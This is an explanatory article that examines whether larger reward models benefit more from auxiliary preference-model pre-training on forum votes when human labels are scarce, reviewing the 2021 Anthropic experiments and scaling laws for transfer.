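# Do larger models gain more from pre-training when labelled data is scarce? The evidence from reward models

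## What is auxiliary pre-training, and what would it mean for a larger model to gain more?

Auxiliary pre-training is an extra stage between a machine-learning model's general training on a large body of text and its final training on the task of interest. It uses plentiful data that is only loosely related to that task, and developers turn to it when data for the task itself is expensive. This is the case for reward models, which score responses so that the ones people prefer get higher scores. Their final training uses human judgements about which of two responses is better, and public data such as forum votes can stand in for those judgements during the auxiliary stage.

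In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic tested auxiliary pre-training on reward models of seven sizes. They reported that with 500 human-labelled comparisons, it helped the larger models and did little for the small ones. If that holds in general, cheap data becomes more useful as models grow. But "larger models gain more" is ambiguous, and much of the evidence that seems to support it supports a different claim.

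### The three stages

General language-model pre-training comes first. The model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in a large body of text. Askell and colleagues trained their models on 400 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages and books, with about a tenth from Python code. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but nothing in its training marked one answer as better than another.

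The auxiliary stage teaches the model a rough version of that distinction. Askell and colleagues built comparisons from public answers on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, comments on the forum site Reddit, and Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism. Each dataset contained millions of pairs. They named the stage preference-model pre-training (PMP) because they call a reward model a preference model.

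The last stage is fine-tuning on the target labels. Each example is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. The label budget is the number of target pairs available for this stage. The fine-tuning sets in the 2021 work typically held thousands to tens of thousands of pairs, so the auxiliary data was at least a hundred times larger.

Developers still use auxiliary pre-training. *Command A* (2025) describes a reward model that Cohere trained first on about 4 million "lower quality" samples, relabelled by a group of other reward models, and then on about 350,000 high-quality ones. Cohere did this because it could not repeat the high-quality data. Its reward models memorised their data, and performance collapsed on a second pass over the same samples. The paper gives the finished model's scores on two benchmarks but none for a model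 that skipped the first stage, so it provides no evidence of how much that stage contributes.

Size here means the number of parameters, which are the values a model adjusts during training. Askell and colleagues used models with 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the one before. These counts exclude the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into lists of numbers at the model's input. The exclusion matters mostly for the smallest models, where embeddings can be a large share of all parameters.

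### Why labels are scarce

A preference label costs money because someone has to read two responses and compare them. Estimates of the price vary a lot. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of open reward models, puts it at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Its annotators, fewer than twenty people, spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair and labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) used what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers to estimate $1.30 to $1.55 per sample for labour alone. At $1.30 each, $1,000 buys 769 examples.

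At that rate, 500 pairs cost about $650, a small sum for an AI company, but commercial data costs far more to organise. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a contract of about $500,000 as a small one, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks and much of the early data discarded for poor quality. Buyers must also book specialists in mathematics or coding weeks ahead. Developers commonly collect labels on responses from the current family of models, so a new family requires a new round of labelling.

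Label quality is also a concern. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. In 2021, Askell and colleagues had asked contractors to compare chat models of different sizes. The contractors' ratings rose steadily up to 13 billion parameters but barely changed between 13 and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues doubted that the two largest models were equally good, and blamed the contractors' light instructions and incentive to finish quickly. If they are right, judging better models takes better-trained people, so each useful label costs more as the models improve.

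Machine-made labels are the obvious remedy for a shortage of human ones. Banerjee and colleagues generated conversations with one language model and had another pick the better response, at a cost of one to two cents a pair. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The question about scarce labels remains relevant even when machine-made ones are cheap, because the cheap labels are well suited to an auxiliary stage, as Cohere's 4 million relabelled samples show.

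### How a reward model learns from a pair

To make a reward model, developers attach a small extra layer, the value head, to a language model. The model reads the prompt and one response. Its internal state at the last token is a long list of numbers summarising what it has read, and the value head turns that list into a single score, r. The same model scores the other response separately.

Training needs a rule that says how bad a pair of scores is, given the human's choice. The standard rule comes from a 1952 model of paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, in which the probability that people prefer one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

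P(good preferred to bad) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_good − r_bad)))

The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, which simplifies to

loss = log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good))

Suppose a model gives the preferred response a score of 1.2 and the other 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the implied probability is 1 / (1 + 0.449), or 0.69, and the loss is log(1.449), or 0.37. If the scores were equal, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. If they were swapped, the loss would be 1.17. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss, which means widening the gap in the right direction. The adjustment shrinks as the gap grows, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has little effect on the parameters. Adding 5 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another.

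Bai and colleagues checked those probabilities against held-out human choices. For reward models trained only on helpfulness data, the probabilities implied by the score differences closely matched how often people preferred each response.

Researchers usually report accuracy instead of loss. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response got the higher score, and guessing gives 50%. It ignores the size of the difference, so the pair above would count as correct at a difference of 0.8 or 0.01. The choice between accuracy and loss can change whether we conclude that larger models gain more.

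### The gain, and the difference between gains

The pre-training gain is performance with the auxiliary stage minus performance without it, at the same model size and the same label budget. Askell and colleagues defined it this way for their fine-tuning tests, with accuracy as the measure. Write A for accuracy, N for model size and D for the label budget:

gain(N, D) = A_with(N, D) − A_without(N, D)

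The size interaction is the change in that gain from a smaller model to a larger one:

size interaction(D) = gain(N_large, D) − gain(N_small, D)

A larger model's extra gain from pre-training is a difference of differences, and computing it takes four trained models. The invented figures below show two model sizes at two label budgets.

| Model size | Label budget | Accuracy without auxiliary stage | Accuracy with it | Gain |
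|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 500 pairs | 55% | 56% | 1 point |
| 10 billion | 500 pairs | 61% | 69% | 8 points |
| 100 million | 5,000 pairs | 61% | 62% | 1 point |
| 10 billion | 5,000 pairs | 72% | 75% | 3 points |

The size interaction is 8 − 1 = 7 points at 500 pairs and 3 − 1 = 2 points at 5,000 pairs. In this made-up example, the larger model gains more at both budgets, and its advantage shrinks as labels become plentiful. The title question is whether the interaction is positive when D is small, as it is here at 500 pairs.

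### Three claims in one phrase

The table also contains two other facts about large models, and people often mix them up with the size interaction.

One claim is that larger models perform better. The 10-billion-parameter model is more accurate than the small one in every matching comparison, and few people dispute the general tendency. Bai and colleagues found that reward-model accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size and with the logarithm of the amount of data. But their models had all gone through PMP, the auxiliary stage, before fine-tuning, so this trend cannot show how much PMP added to any of them.

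Another is that larger models need fewer labels. Without any auxiliary stage, the large model in the table reaches 61% on 500 pairs, while the small one needs 5,000. This is a claim about data efficiency, which Je and Raffel (2025) describe in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* as the number of labelled examples a task takes to reach a desired level of performance. They measured it by fine-tuning one 8-billion-parameter model on 50 to 5,000 examples of each of 30 tasks. Some tasks needed a few dozen examples and others needed thousands, so data efficiency depends heavily on the task even when model size is fixed, and 500 labels can be severe scarcity for one task but close to plenty for another.

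Neither fact implies that larger models gain more from the auxiliary stage. If the stage adds 4 points to both "without" figures at 500 pairs, the small model goes from 55% to 59% and the large one from 61% to 65%. The large model is still better and still needs fewer labels, but the size interaction is zero. If the stage instead adds 6 points to the small model and 2 to the large one, the interaction is negative, even though the large model is still ahead at 63% against 61%.

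An experiment therefore has to vary the auxiliary stage as well as model size, and many good experiments have no reason to. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the amount of preference data limits what a language model can gain by optimising against a reward model's scores. They varied the reward model's size (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters) and the number of training comparisons (up to 300,000), but had no auxiliary stage, so their experiment can't measure the gain from auxiliary pre-training.

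### A gain over what?

"Performance without it" hides one more ambiguity. Two research traditions use the word pre-training, and they subtract different things.

In one, the comparison model starts with random parameters and trains only on the target data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) used this comparison in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pre-training on ordinary text and fine-tuning on Python code. They measured the benefit as effective data transferred, the extra target data a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to match the pre-trained one. For a 40-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, this was about a thousand times the fine-tuning data. They also found that, on a small fixed dataset, from-scratch models stopped improving as model size increased, while pre-trained models kept improving.

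In the reward-model experiments of Askell and colleagues, both sides of the subtraction already had general language pre-training. Only the PMP stage differed.

This changes what a size interaction means. When the baseline is trained from scratch, the gap can widen with size simply because the baseline stops improving. A baseline already pre-trained on text also improves with size, and the auxiliary stage has to add to that improvement. The gains from text pre-training and from the auxiliary stage could even move in opposite directions as models grow. Larger models might gain more from text pre-training because it teaches them most of what forum votes would have taught, which would leave less for the auxiliary stage to add.

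The second comparison is the practical one for people who build reward models because, according to Lambert, they normally start by converting an existing language model. Results measured against training from scratch can still suggest how transfer depends on size, but they apply to the 2021 finding only by analogy.

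## What did the 2021 reward-model experiments find?

Askell and colleagues found that, with 500 preference pairs, preference model pre-training (PMP) significantly improved models above about 1 billion parameters but "does not appear to benefit small models". With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but by less. Larger models therefore benefited more from PMP, but this difference shrank as labelled data increased.

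The main aim of this work was to reduce the number of expensive labels needed to train reward models. The effect of model size was a secondary question, covered in one short paragraph and a few plots, and the experimental design suits it less well than the main aim.

### The models

The seven models range from 4 layers to 64, and the width of each layer increases in proportion to the number of layers. All seven were trained on the same 400 billion tokens of text, so little other than size could cause a difference between them.

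All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones had less text relative to their size. The smallest was trained on about 31,000 tokens per parameter and the largest on about 8. If the largest models had learned less of what they could from ordinary text, an extra training stage may have had more to add. The experiment cannot separate that possibility from an effect of size itself.

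### Turning votes and edits into comparisons

Most of the auxiliary data came from Stack Exchange. Askell and colleagues gave each answer a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, and added a point if the asker had accepted it. Answers with negative votes scored −1. They then sampled two answers to the same question with different scores and labelled the higher-scoring one as better. Small differences in votes often don't affect the score. For example, answers with 12 and 15 upvotes both score 4, so they can't form a pair unless the asker accepted one of them. This procedure gave 5.8 million training pairs.

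Reddit supplied 1.1 million pairs. Each pair is two comment threads that are identical except for the last comment, and the thread whose last comment had more upvotes counts as better. The researchers used only forums they considered high in quality, such as AskHistorians and explainlikeimfive. They left out AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they behaved badly, because it overlaps with one of the tests described below, and a gain on that test might have come from seeing the same material twice.

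The 1.4 million Wikipedia pairs come from reverted edits rather than votes. When an editor reverted a change and noted "suspected vandalism", the researchers paired the section before the revert with the section after it, and labelled the restored version as better.

The results by model size come from a mixture of all three sources, with 8.3 million pairs, about 70% of them from Stack Exchange. Askell and colleagues split each comparison into two good-or-bad judgements, which doubled the count to 16.6 million, and combined the reward-model loss with ordinary language modelling on the better text. Each model trained on the mixture once, in batches of 512 pairs, for roughly 32,000 parameter updates. The researchers cut texts off at 1,024 tokens, so this stage covered at most 34 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the general pre-training.

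Some of this text was probably already in the general pre-training data, which included Stack Exchange and Wikipedia. For those sources, the main new information was which version people had preferred.

### Seven tests, only one of them close to the real job

The researchers fine-tuned models with and without PMP separately on seven datasets. Only one of these, Learn to Summarize, closely resembles the work that reward models do in practice. It pairs two summaries of the same article, many of them written by language models, and trained workers marked the better one. The researchers used 64,000 pairs for training and 29,000 for testing.

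HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a described event. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built it by selecting machine-written wrong answers that fooled the models of the time. People got over 95% right, while the best models got under 48%. For fine-tuning, Askell and colleagues paired the right continuation with a randomly chosen wrong one.

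The other five datasets come from the Ethics benchmark, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues created to test whether language models can predict widely shared moral judgements (*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, 2020). They avoided real dilemmas and removed examples on which their annotators disagreed. One item in the Deontology set lists excuses for refusing to walk someone's dog. It is reasonable to refuse because the dog had a walk half an hour ago, but not because the neighbours don't walk theirs. Each dataset has about 14,000 to 28,000 training examples. Askell and colleagues turned the four datasets with yes-or-no labels into preference pairs by attaching the right label and the wrong label to the same text.

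| Dataset | What the model should score higher | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Learn to Summarize | The summary a worker preferred | 50% |
| HellaSwag | The sensible continuation | Below 50% |
| Commonsense Morality | The right verdict on whether an action was clearly wrong | 50% |
| Utilitarianism | The more pleasant of two situations | 50% |
| Deontology | The right verdict on an excuse or a duty | 6.3% |
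| Justice | The right verdict on a reason for unequal treatment, or on what someone deserves | 6.3% |
| Virtue | The right verdict on whether a trait fits a character | 8.2% |

The figures at the bottom of the table are low because Justice, Deontology and Virtue group related items, and a group counts as correct only if the model gets every item right. A Justice group has four items, so guessing succeeds one time in sixteen.

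This matters for the size question because the headline results are averages over all seven datasets, and group scoring can make the gain from PMP appear to depend on model size when it does not. Suppose PMP raises a small model's accuracy on single items from 60% to 70%, and a large model's from 80% to 90%. Both gain 10 points. If errors are independent, the small model's score on groups of four rises by 11 points, from 13% to 24%, and the large model's rises by 25, from 41% to 66%. If three of the seven datasets were scored this way and gains on the other four were equal, the large model's average gain would be about 6 points higher than the small one's.

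Askell and colleagues also plotted the Bradley–Terry loss by model size, and they cite that plot when they give the threshold of about 1 billion parameters. This loss is averaged over individual pairs, without grouping, so group scoring probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, though it could still exaggerate it in the accuracy figures.

### The gain by model size

The 1-billion-parameter threshold falls between the 810-million and 2.7-billion models, with four of the seven sizes below it and three above. The data therefore support a contrast between these two groups more strongly than the idea that the gain grows with every increase in size. The researchers word that idea cautiously, writing that auxiliary data transfers to a variety of tasks with an effect that "seems to grow with model size".

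The paper presents the gains by model size only as plotted curves. The curves with and without PMP separate among the larger models, but a reader can't calculate to within a point or two how much the gain from PMP changes with model size.

The statement that small models did not benefit from PMP is also less firm than it looks. It seems to conflict with the caption of another plot, on the 52-billion-parameter model, where Askell and colleagues write that "similar positive results were also seen for the smaller models". Perhaps "smaller" there means 2.7 and 13 billion parameters. Or perhaps the small models did gain at larger label budgets, since the plot covers a range of budgets and the negative statement concerns 500 pairs. The paper does not settle which explanation is right. The 2021 work is therefore poor evidence that PMP is useless for small models in general, but it does support the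 narrower claim that any benefit to them at 500 pairs was too small to notice in an average over seven datasets.

### What "500 pairs" meant in training

Fine-tuning used batches of 32 pairs, so one pass over 500 pairs updated the parameters about 16 times. PMP had already updated them about 32,000 times.

The learning curves plot accuracy against the number of pairs used so far, and the learning rate stayed constant. The result at 500 pairs therefore looks like a reading taken early in a longer run, not the end of a separate run on 500 pairs. If so, it measures how quickly a model picks up a new task. A developer with only 500 labels would face a slightly different problem, because they could train on those labels several times or raise the learning rate.

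It is unclear whether extra passes over the data would help the models without PMP catch up. Askell and colleagues made four passes over the Ethics data because this improved performance, whereas repeated data ruined Cohere's reward models. If extra passes did close the gap, PMP would be saving large models training steps more than labels, and the practical case for it would be weaker.

### The largest model

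During PMP, Askell and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the votes and reverts in auxiliary pairs held back from training. The loss fell with model size, but the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, did not fit the trend. They did not know why, but they offered three possible reasons. There might have been too little auxiliary data for a model of that size. The labels might be so noisy that no model could do much better, which is plausible for forum votes. Or the training settings, such as the learning rate, might have suited the other models better.

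The 52-billion model nevertheless "transfers significantly better than the smaller models", as Askell and colleagues put it. This suggests that how well a model predicts forum votes is an unreliable guide to how much PMP will help it later. If too little data or poor settings held the largest model back, a better-run PMP stage might have helped it more, and the experiment understates how much the gain from PMP grows with model size. If noisy labels held it back, more forum votes of the same kind would bring little improvement.

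The largest model would probably have been the most accurate even without PMP, so the remark about transfer is not by itself evidence that this model gained more from it.

### Is there something special about 1 billion parameters?

The threshold might come from the tests more than from PMP. Askell and colleagues also plotted the best loss each model size reached on each fine-tuning dataset. Larger models always did better, but the improvement was often not smooth, and on some datasets it seemed to speed up at hundreds of millions of parameters.

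Anthropic's next paper on reward models contains a more striking example. Bai and colleagues used the same seven sizes and found a "fairly sharp change in behavior" on Learn to Summarize between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion. That range includes the 1-billion threshold. They wondered whether it had to do with the summaries themselves, which came from a 6-billion-parameter model. On their own data about helpfulness they found no such jump, and could roughly fit the accuracy of all sizes with one formula:

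accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of preference pairs. Under this formula, making a model four times larger adds the same small amount of accuracy whatever its original size.

All of those models had gone through PMP, so the jump on summaries has at least two possible explanations. PMP may start to work at around that size, or judging these summaries may be too hard for smaller models, whatever their training. In the second case, small models with 500 pairs would score near chance with or without PMP, and the subtraction would show no gain for reasons that have little to do with auxiliary data. Learn to Summarize is only one of the seven datasets in the 2021 average, so it can't explain the threshold by itself. But it is the most relevant one for reward models, and a threshold that depends on the task is a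 poor rule for deciding when PMP is worthwhile.

### Variation between tests, and between runs

The results differed between the datasets that make up the average. For the 52-billion-parameter model, Askell and colleagues published a learning curve for each dataset, and found that PMP improved label efficiency "in most cases", especially below about 10,000 pairs. They did not publish curves in this detail for the other six sizes. We can therefore check which tasks contributed to the largest model's gain, but not whether small models gained on none of the seven tasks or gained on some and lost on others.

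The PMP results also have no error bars, and the researchers report no repeated runs with different random seeds. The paper's only error bars are for a separate experiment in which contractors rated chat models. The choice of test questions probably adds little noise, because the test sets contain thousands of examples. Training could add more, because after only 16 updates a model's accuracy may depend a good deal on which pairs came first. In a related comparison between two ways of labelling the auxiliary data, Askell and colleagues mention "significant variance" and average over the datasets for that reason.

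Only the three largest models benefited. Because each size was a separate run, random variation would seldom produce such a neat division. It could easily produce a false difference between two neighbouring sizes, such as 13 and 52 billion parameters, so the ranking among the large models is much less reliable than the contrast between large and small.

### How later researchers saw it

The most direct successor to this work is *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), in which a group at Alibaba and Fudan University trained reward models on a larger collection of forum votes. *WorldPM* describes the 2021 study as "limited to small datasets and in-distribution testing" and adds that the study did not explore how preference pre-training itself scales.

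Askell and colleagues compared model sizes using two amounts of human preference data, the larger of which was 5,000 samples, but their training set for summaries was more than ten times as big. Wang and colleagues are therefore a little harsh in writing that the earlier team could only experiment with 5,000 samples. Askell and colleagues also examined how the loss during PMP changes with model size. In the comparison by size, however, every model made exactly one pass over all the auxiliary data, so the results don't show whether a tenth of the forum votes would have been enough, or whether the largest model needed more of them than the others did.

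The complaint about in-distribution testing is fair, and more important. "In-distribution" means that the test examples came from the same source as the fine-tuning examples, so a model fine-tuned on summaries was tested on more summaries from the same collection. Reward models in use have to judge responses from newer language models, on subjects that their labels never covered. Askell and colleagues did not measure whether PMP helps a fine-tuned model with such unfamiliar material at any of the seven sizes.

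## What does the scaling law for transfer predict?

Seven model sizes at two label budgets, with results shown only as curves, are too little data to fit a reliable formula. Earlier in 2021, however, Hernandez and colleagues at OpenAI had fitted a scaling law for a simpler kind of transfer, in which language models learned ordinary text first and Python code afterwards. A scaling law is an equation that relates performance to quantities such as model size and amount of data. This one gives a quantitative reason to expect larger models to gain more from pre-training, but much less reason to expect them to gain more from preference-model pre-training (PMP).

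### Measuring transfer in units of data

Hernandez and colleagues trained three groups of models on Python. The first started from scratch, the second was pre-trained on text, and the third was pre-trained on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. They varied model size and the amount of Python by about four orders of magnitude each, and stopped each run when performance on held-out Python was at its best. They measured performance by loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better.

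"Scaling Laws for Transfer" measures the benefit of pre-training as the effective data transferred, D_T, in characters of Python, rather than as a difference in loss. If a pre-trained model is fine-tuned on 1 million characters, and a model of the same size trained from scratch needs 50 million to reach the same loss, D_T is 49 million characters.

D_T followed a simple law:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

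Here D_F is the number of Python characters used for fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters, excluding embeddings. For transfer from text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies D_T by 10^0.38, or 2.4, while increasing the amount of Python tenfold multiplies it by only 1.5. Since β is about twice α, Hernandez and colleagues equate a tenfold increase in model size with roughly a hundredfold increase in fine-tuning data.

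The law holds only when data is scarce. For each model size, "Scaling Laws for Transfer" estimates how much Python data would bring the loss within 1% of what unlimited Python data would give. It calls anything up to a tenth of that amount the low-data regime.

### A worked example

Dividing the total effective data by the real data gives a multiplier. In the low-data regime D_T is much larger than D_F, so the total is roughly D_T:

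multiplier = (D_F + D_T) / D_F ≈ D_T / D_F = k · N^β / D_F^(1−α)

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of data, N^0.38 is about 774 and D_F^0.82 is about 31,000. The multiplier is 19,000 × 774 / 31,000, or about 470. The same calculation for other model sizes and amounts of data gives this table.

| Model size | 300,000 characters | 3 million characters | 30 million characters |
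|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 470 | 72 | 11 |
| 400 million | 1,140 | 170 | 26 |
| 4 billion | 2,730 | 410 | 63 |

Increasing the parameters tenfold raises the multiplier by a factor of 2.4 in every column, while increasing the fine-tuning data tenfold cuts it by a factor of 6.6 in every row. So pre-training helps most when the model is large and has little fine-tuning data, but in the low-data regime the ratio between a larger model's multiplier and a smaller one's is the same for any amount of fine-tuning data.

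These figures are approximate. For the smallest model and dataset here, Hernandez and colleagues read a figure of about 1,000 off their curves, which is twice what the fitted law gives. That discrepancy is nearly as large as the effect of a tenfold change in model size, so the trend across many runs is more trustworthy than a comparison between two of them. The bottom row is also an extrapolation, since their largest model seems to have had only one or two billion parameters.

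### Why the gap in loss widens with size

A larger data multiplier doesn't necessarily mean a larger improvement in performance, because extra data may do little for a model that already has plenty. The gap in loss widens here because the pre-trained models kept improving with size, while the from-scratch models stopped improving because they had too little data.

The size of the effect depends on how quickly loss falls with data. Hernandez and colleagues suggest putting D_T into an earlier law for from-scratch models, in which loss is proportional to D^(−a) when data is the bottleneck. The from-scratch loss then depends on D_F but not on N, and the pre-trained loss equals the from-scratch loss divided by multiplier^a. If a were 0.1, pre-training would reduce the loss at 300,000 characters by 46% for a model with 40 million parameters, 51% for one with 400 million and 55% for one with 4 billion.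 These percentages are only illustrative, because Hernandez and colleagues could not fit the earlier law well to their own from-scratch runs.

Because the baseline is flat, "larger models gain more from pre-training" means nothing more here than "larger pre-trained models perform better".

How flat the baseline is depends partly on how well it was trained. Hernandez and colleagues used settings tuned for natural language and did not adjust them for small datasets. On the smallest ones, training ended before the learning rate had finished its initial warm-up. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models from scratch on a fixed 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned the weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, and found that their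 largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With that change, loss fell steadily with size:

loss ≈ 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43, with N in billions

Under this formula, going from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters lowers the loss from about 3.78 to 3.47, but no model, however large, gets below 3.43. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar experiment with five model sizes and four amounts of data, in which the best weight decay was again far above the standard value. So models trained from scratch can keep improving as they get larger, though by less and less as the loss nears its limit. Some of the widening gap on Python may have come from a badly trained baseline. Neither of these later experiments repeats the comparison with pre-trained models, so it is hard to say how much.

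### When pre-training does harm

Pre-training made some small models worse. With more than 100 million characters of Python, models with 1 million parameters did better when trained from scratch than when pre-trained on text. Small pre-trained models did not catch up with those trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times the data that a model of their size could use well. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, suggesting that pre-training leaves the parameters in a state from which they adapt poorly. They did not check whether better training settings would fix it, and they thought large models might behave differently.

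Ossification means that pre-training hurts small models, so it could make larger models appear to benefit more. But it appeared when target data was abundant, unlike a setting with only 500 labels.

Longer pre-training can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning on an ordinary dataset. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, saved at different points in its pre-training. After fine-tuning on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction-following than the version pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. They argue that longer pre-training makes a model's parameters more fragile, so the same amount of change to them destroys more of what the model has learned.

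This harm did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that model was trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, against 3,000 for the smaller model, so it may not have reached the point where harm begins. The smallest model in the 2021 reward-model experiments had been trained on about 31,000 tokens per parameter before PMP began. If fragility depends on that ratio, the small models may have responded badly to further training because they were overtrained rather than because they were small.

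### Would the law hold for reward models?

Hernandez and colleagues warn that they measured transfer only to Python and only for next-token prediction. They did not know how far the findings would generalise to supervised learning, where a model learns from labels. Reward modelling is supervised, and its data comes in very different units. A Python file of 300,000 characters gives a model about 100,000 tokens to predict, whereas 500 preference pairs give it 500 labels, each carrying at most one bit of information. The constant k therefore can't apply to reward models, and there is no particular reason to think the exponents would.

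The baseline is a bigger obstacle, since PMP is added to a model that has already learned from text. The closest thing to PMP in the Python experiments is the addition of code in other languages, which is plentiful and more closely related to the target than text is. Hernandez and colleagues fitted the law separately for each kind of pre-training:

text only: D_T = 19,000 · D_F^0.18 · N^0.38

text and other code: D_T = 210,000 · D_F^0.096 · N^0.38

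The exponent on model size is the same in both, so N cancels when we divide the second by the first:

benefit of adding other code ≈ 11 / D_F^0.084

At 300,000 characters, adding related data makes the effective data about 3.8 times larger, whether the model has 40 million parameters or 4 billion. With the same illustrative a = 0.1, this lowers the loss by about 13% at every size. Larger models start from a lower loss, so their absolute gain is slightly smaller. The scaling law for transfer thus predicts that the gain from text pre-training over no pre-training depends strongly on model size, while the gain from adding related data over text alone is approximately independent of it.

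The analogy is imperfect because the other code replaced half of the text instead of following it as a separate stage, and because training a model to compare responses may have different effects from training it to predict more tokens. Still, it matches the reward-model experiments better than the usual comparison with training from scratch does, and it suggests a different pattern from the one Askell and colleagues found. Either PMP works differently from extra code, or something else about their experiment, such as the choice of tests, produced the pattern.

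### Have later scaling laws settled it?

A law that settled the question would need three variables: model size, the amount of pre-training and the amount of target data. It would also need to allow the benefit of one to depend on another. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, set out to include all three, but dropped model size because the extra runs would have cost too much. The published study uses a single 2.8-billion-parameter model, saved at 15 points in its pre-training and fine-tuned on five datasets. Its law is

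L = (A · p^(−α) + G) · f^(−β) + E

where L is the loss, p is the number of pre-training steps, f is the amount of fine-tuning data and E is loss that no amount of training removes. (The exponents are new ones, unrelated to those in the Python law.) G is the transfer gap, which is what remains inside the brackets after unlimited pre-training. It ranged from 0.17 for recent mathematics papers to 2.57 for invented biographies set in a fictional universe, so the usefulness of the same pre-training varied greatly with the target.

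Barnett speculates that the transfer gap, G, shrinks as models grow, and that this explains why pre-training works so well for large models. Even if the gap shrinks, the gain from pre-training need not grow. With no pre-training, the law reduces to (A + G) · f^(−β) + E. After very long pre-training, the loss approaches G · f^(−β) + E. The gain is the difference, A · f^(−β), which doesn't depend on G. If larger models had a smaller G and the same A, their loss would be lower by the same amount with and without pre-training. The gain grows with model size only if A does, and results from a single model size can't show whether it does.

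Other researchers have varied model size but left out the untrained baseline. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fine-tuned models of 1 to 16 billion parameters on translation and summarisation, and proposed

loss = A / (N^α · D_F^β) + E

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) tested the same formula on five model sizes, from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, and 12 kinds of text. The formula's average error was 0.89%, compared with 1.36% for a version in which size and data contribute separately. Because the formula multiplies the effects of size and data, a larger pre-trained model has its biggest advantage when data is scarce. That advantage shrinks slowly as data increases. For scientific papers, where β was 0.10, ten times the data reduces the advantage by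 only a fifth.

The value of model size also varied with the kind of text. The exponents Bethune and colleagues report imply that ten times the parameters is worth about 15 times the fine-tuning data for GitHub code, but only about twice the data for a set of mathematics problems. Under the Python law, the figure was near 100 times. An exponent measured on one target is evidently a poor guide to another, even when both are code. Since every model in these two studies had been pre-trained, neither study can show how much pre-training added at each size. Zhang and colleagues describe their work as orthogonal to the question Hernandez and colleagues asked.

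Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, came closer to the PMP set-up, because they studied a second stage of training added to a first. In more than 450 runs, they varied the number of tokens in each stage (D₁ and D₂), and they fitted a law that includes model size to runs with 15 million to 1 billion parameters:

L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + B · N^(−β) + E

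The law quantifies something like ossification, in which more first-stage training gives the second stage a better start but makes it learn more slowly. Model size has a separate term, so extra first-stage training lowers the loss by the same amount at every size, and the size interaction is exactly zero. Liew and Kato chose this form because it is consistent with standard scaling laws, and it fitted well when the second stage was code. But they did not set out to test for an interaction, and they had far more second-stage data than someone with a few hundred labels.

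Researchers who did look for an interaction between model size and pre-training found a positive one. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026) finds that, for models of brain scans, the fitted benefit of more pre-training data rises with model size. In *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition*, Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers of particle jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions, with and without pre-training, using 12 model sizes and five random seeds. When the pre-training data included the more complex jets that resembled the target task, the benefit grew with model size. Jet classification is supervised learning, so this result removes one doubt about applying the Python result to reward models. But the baseline was again trained from scratch, the largest model had only 10.5 million parameters, and labels were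 plentiful, with about 77 million labelled jets used for fine-tuning.

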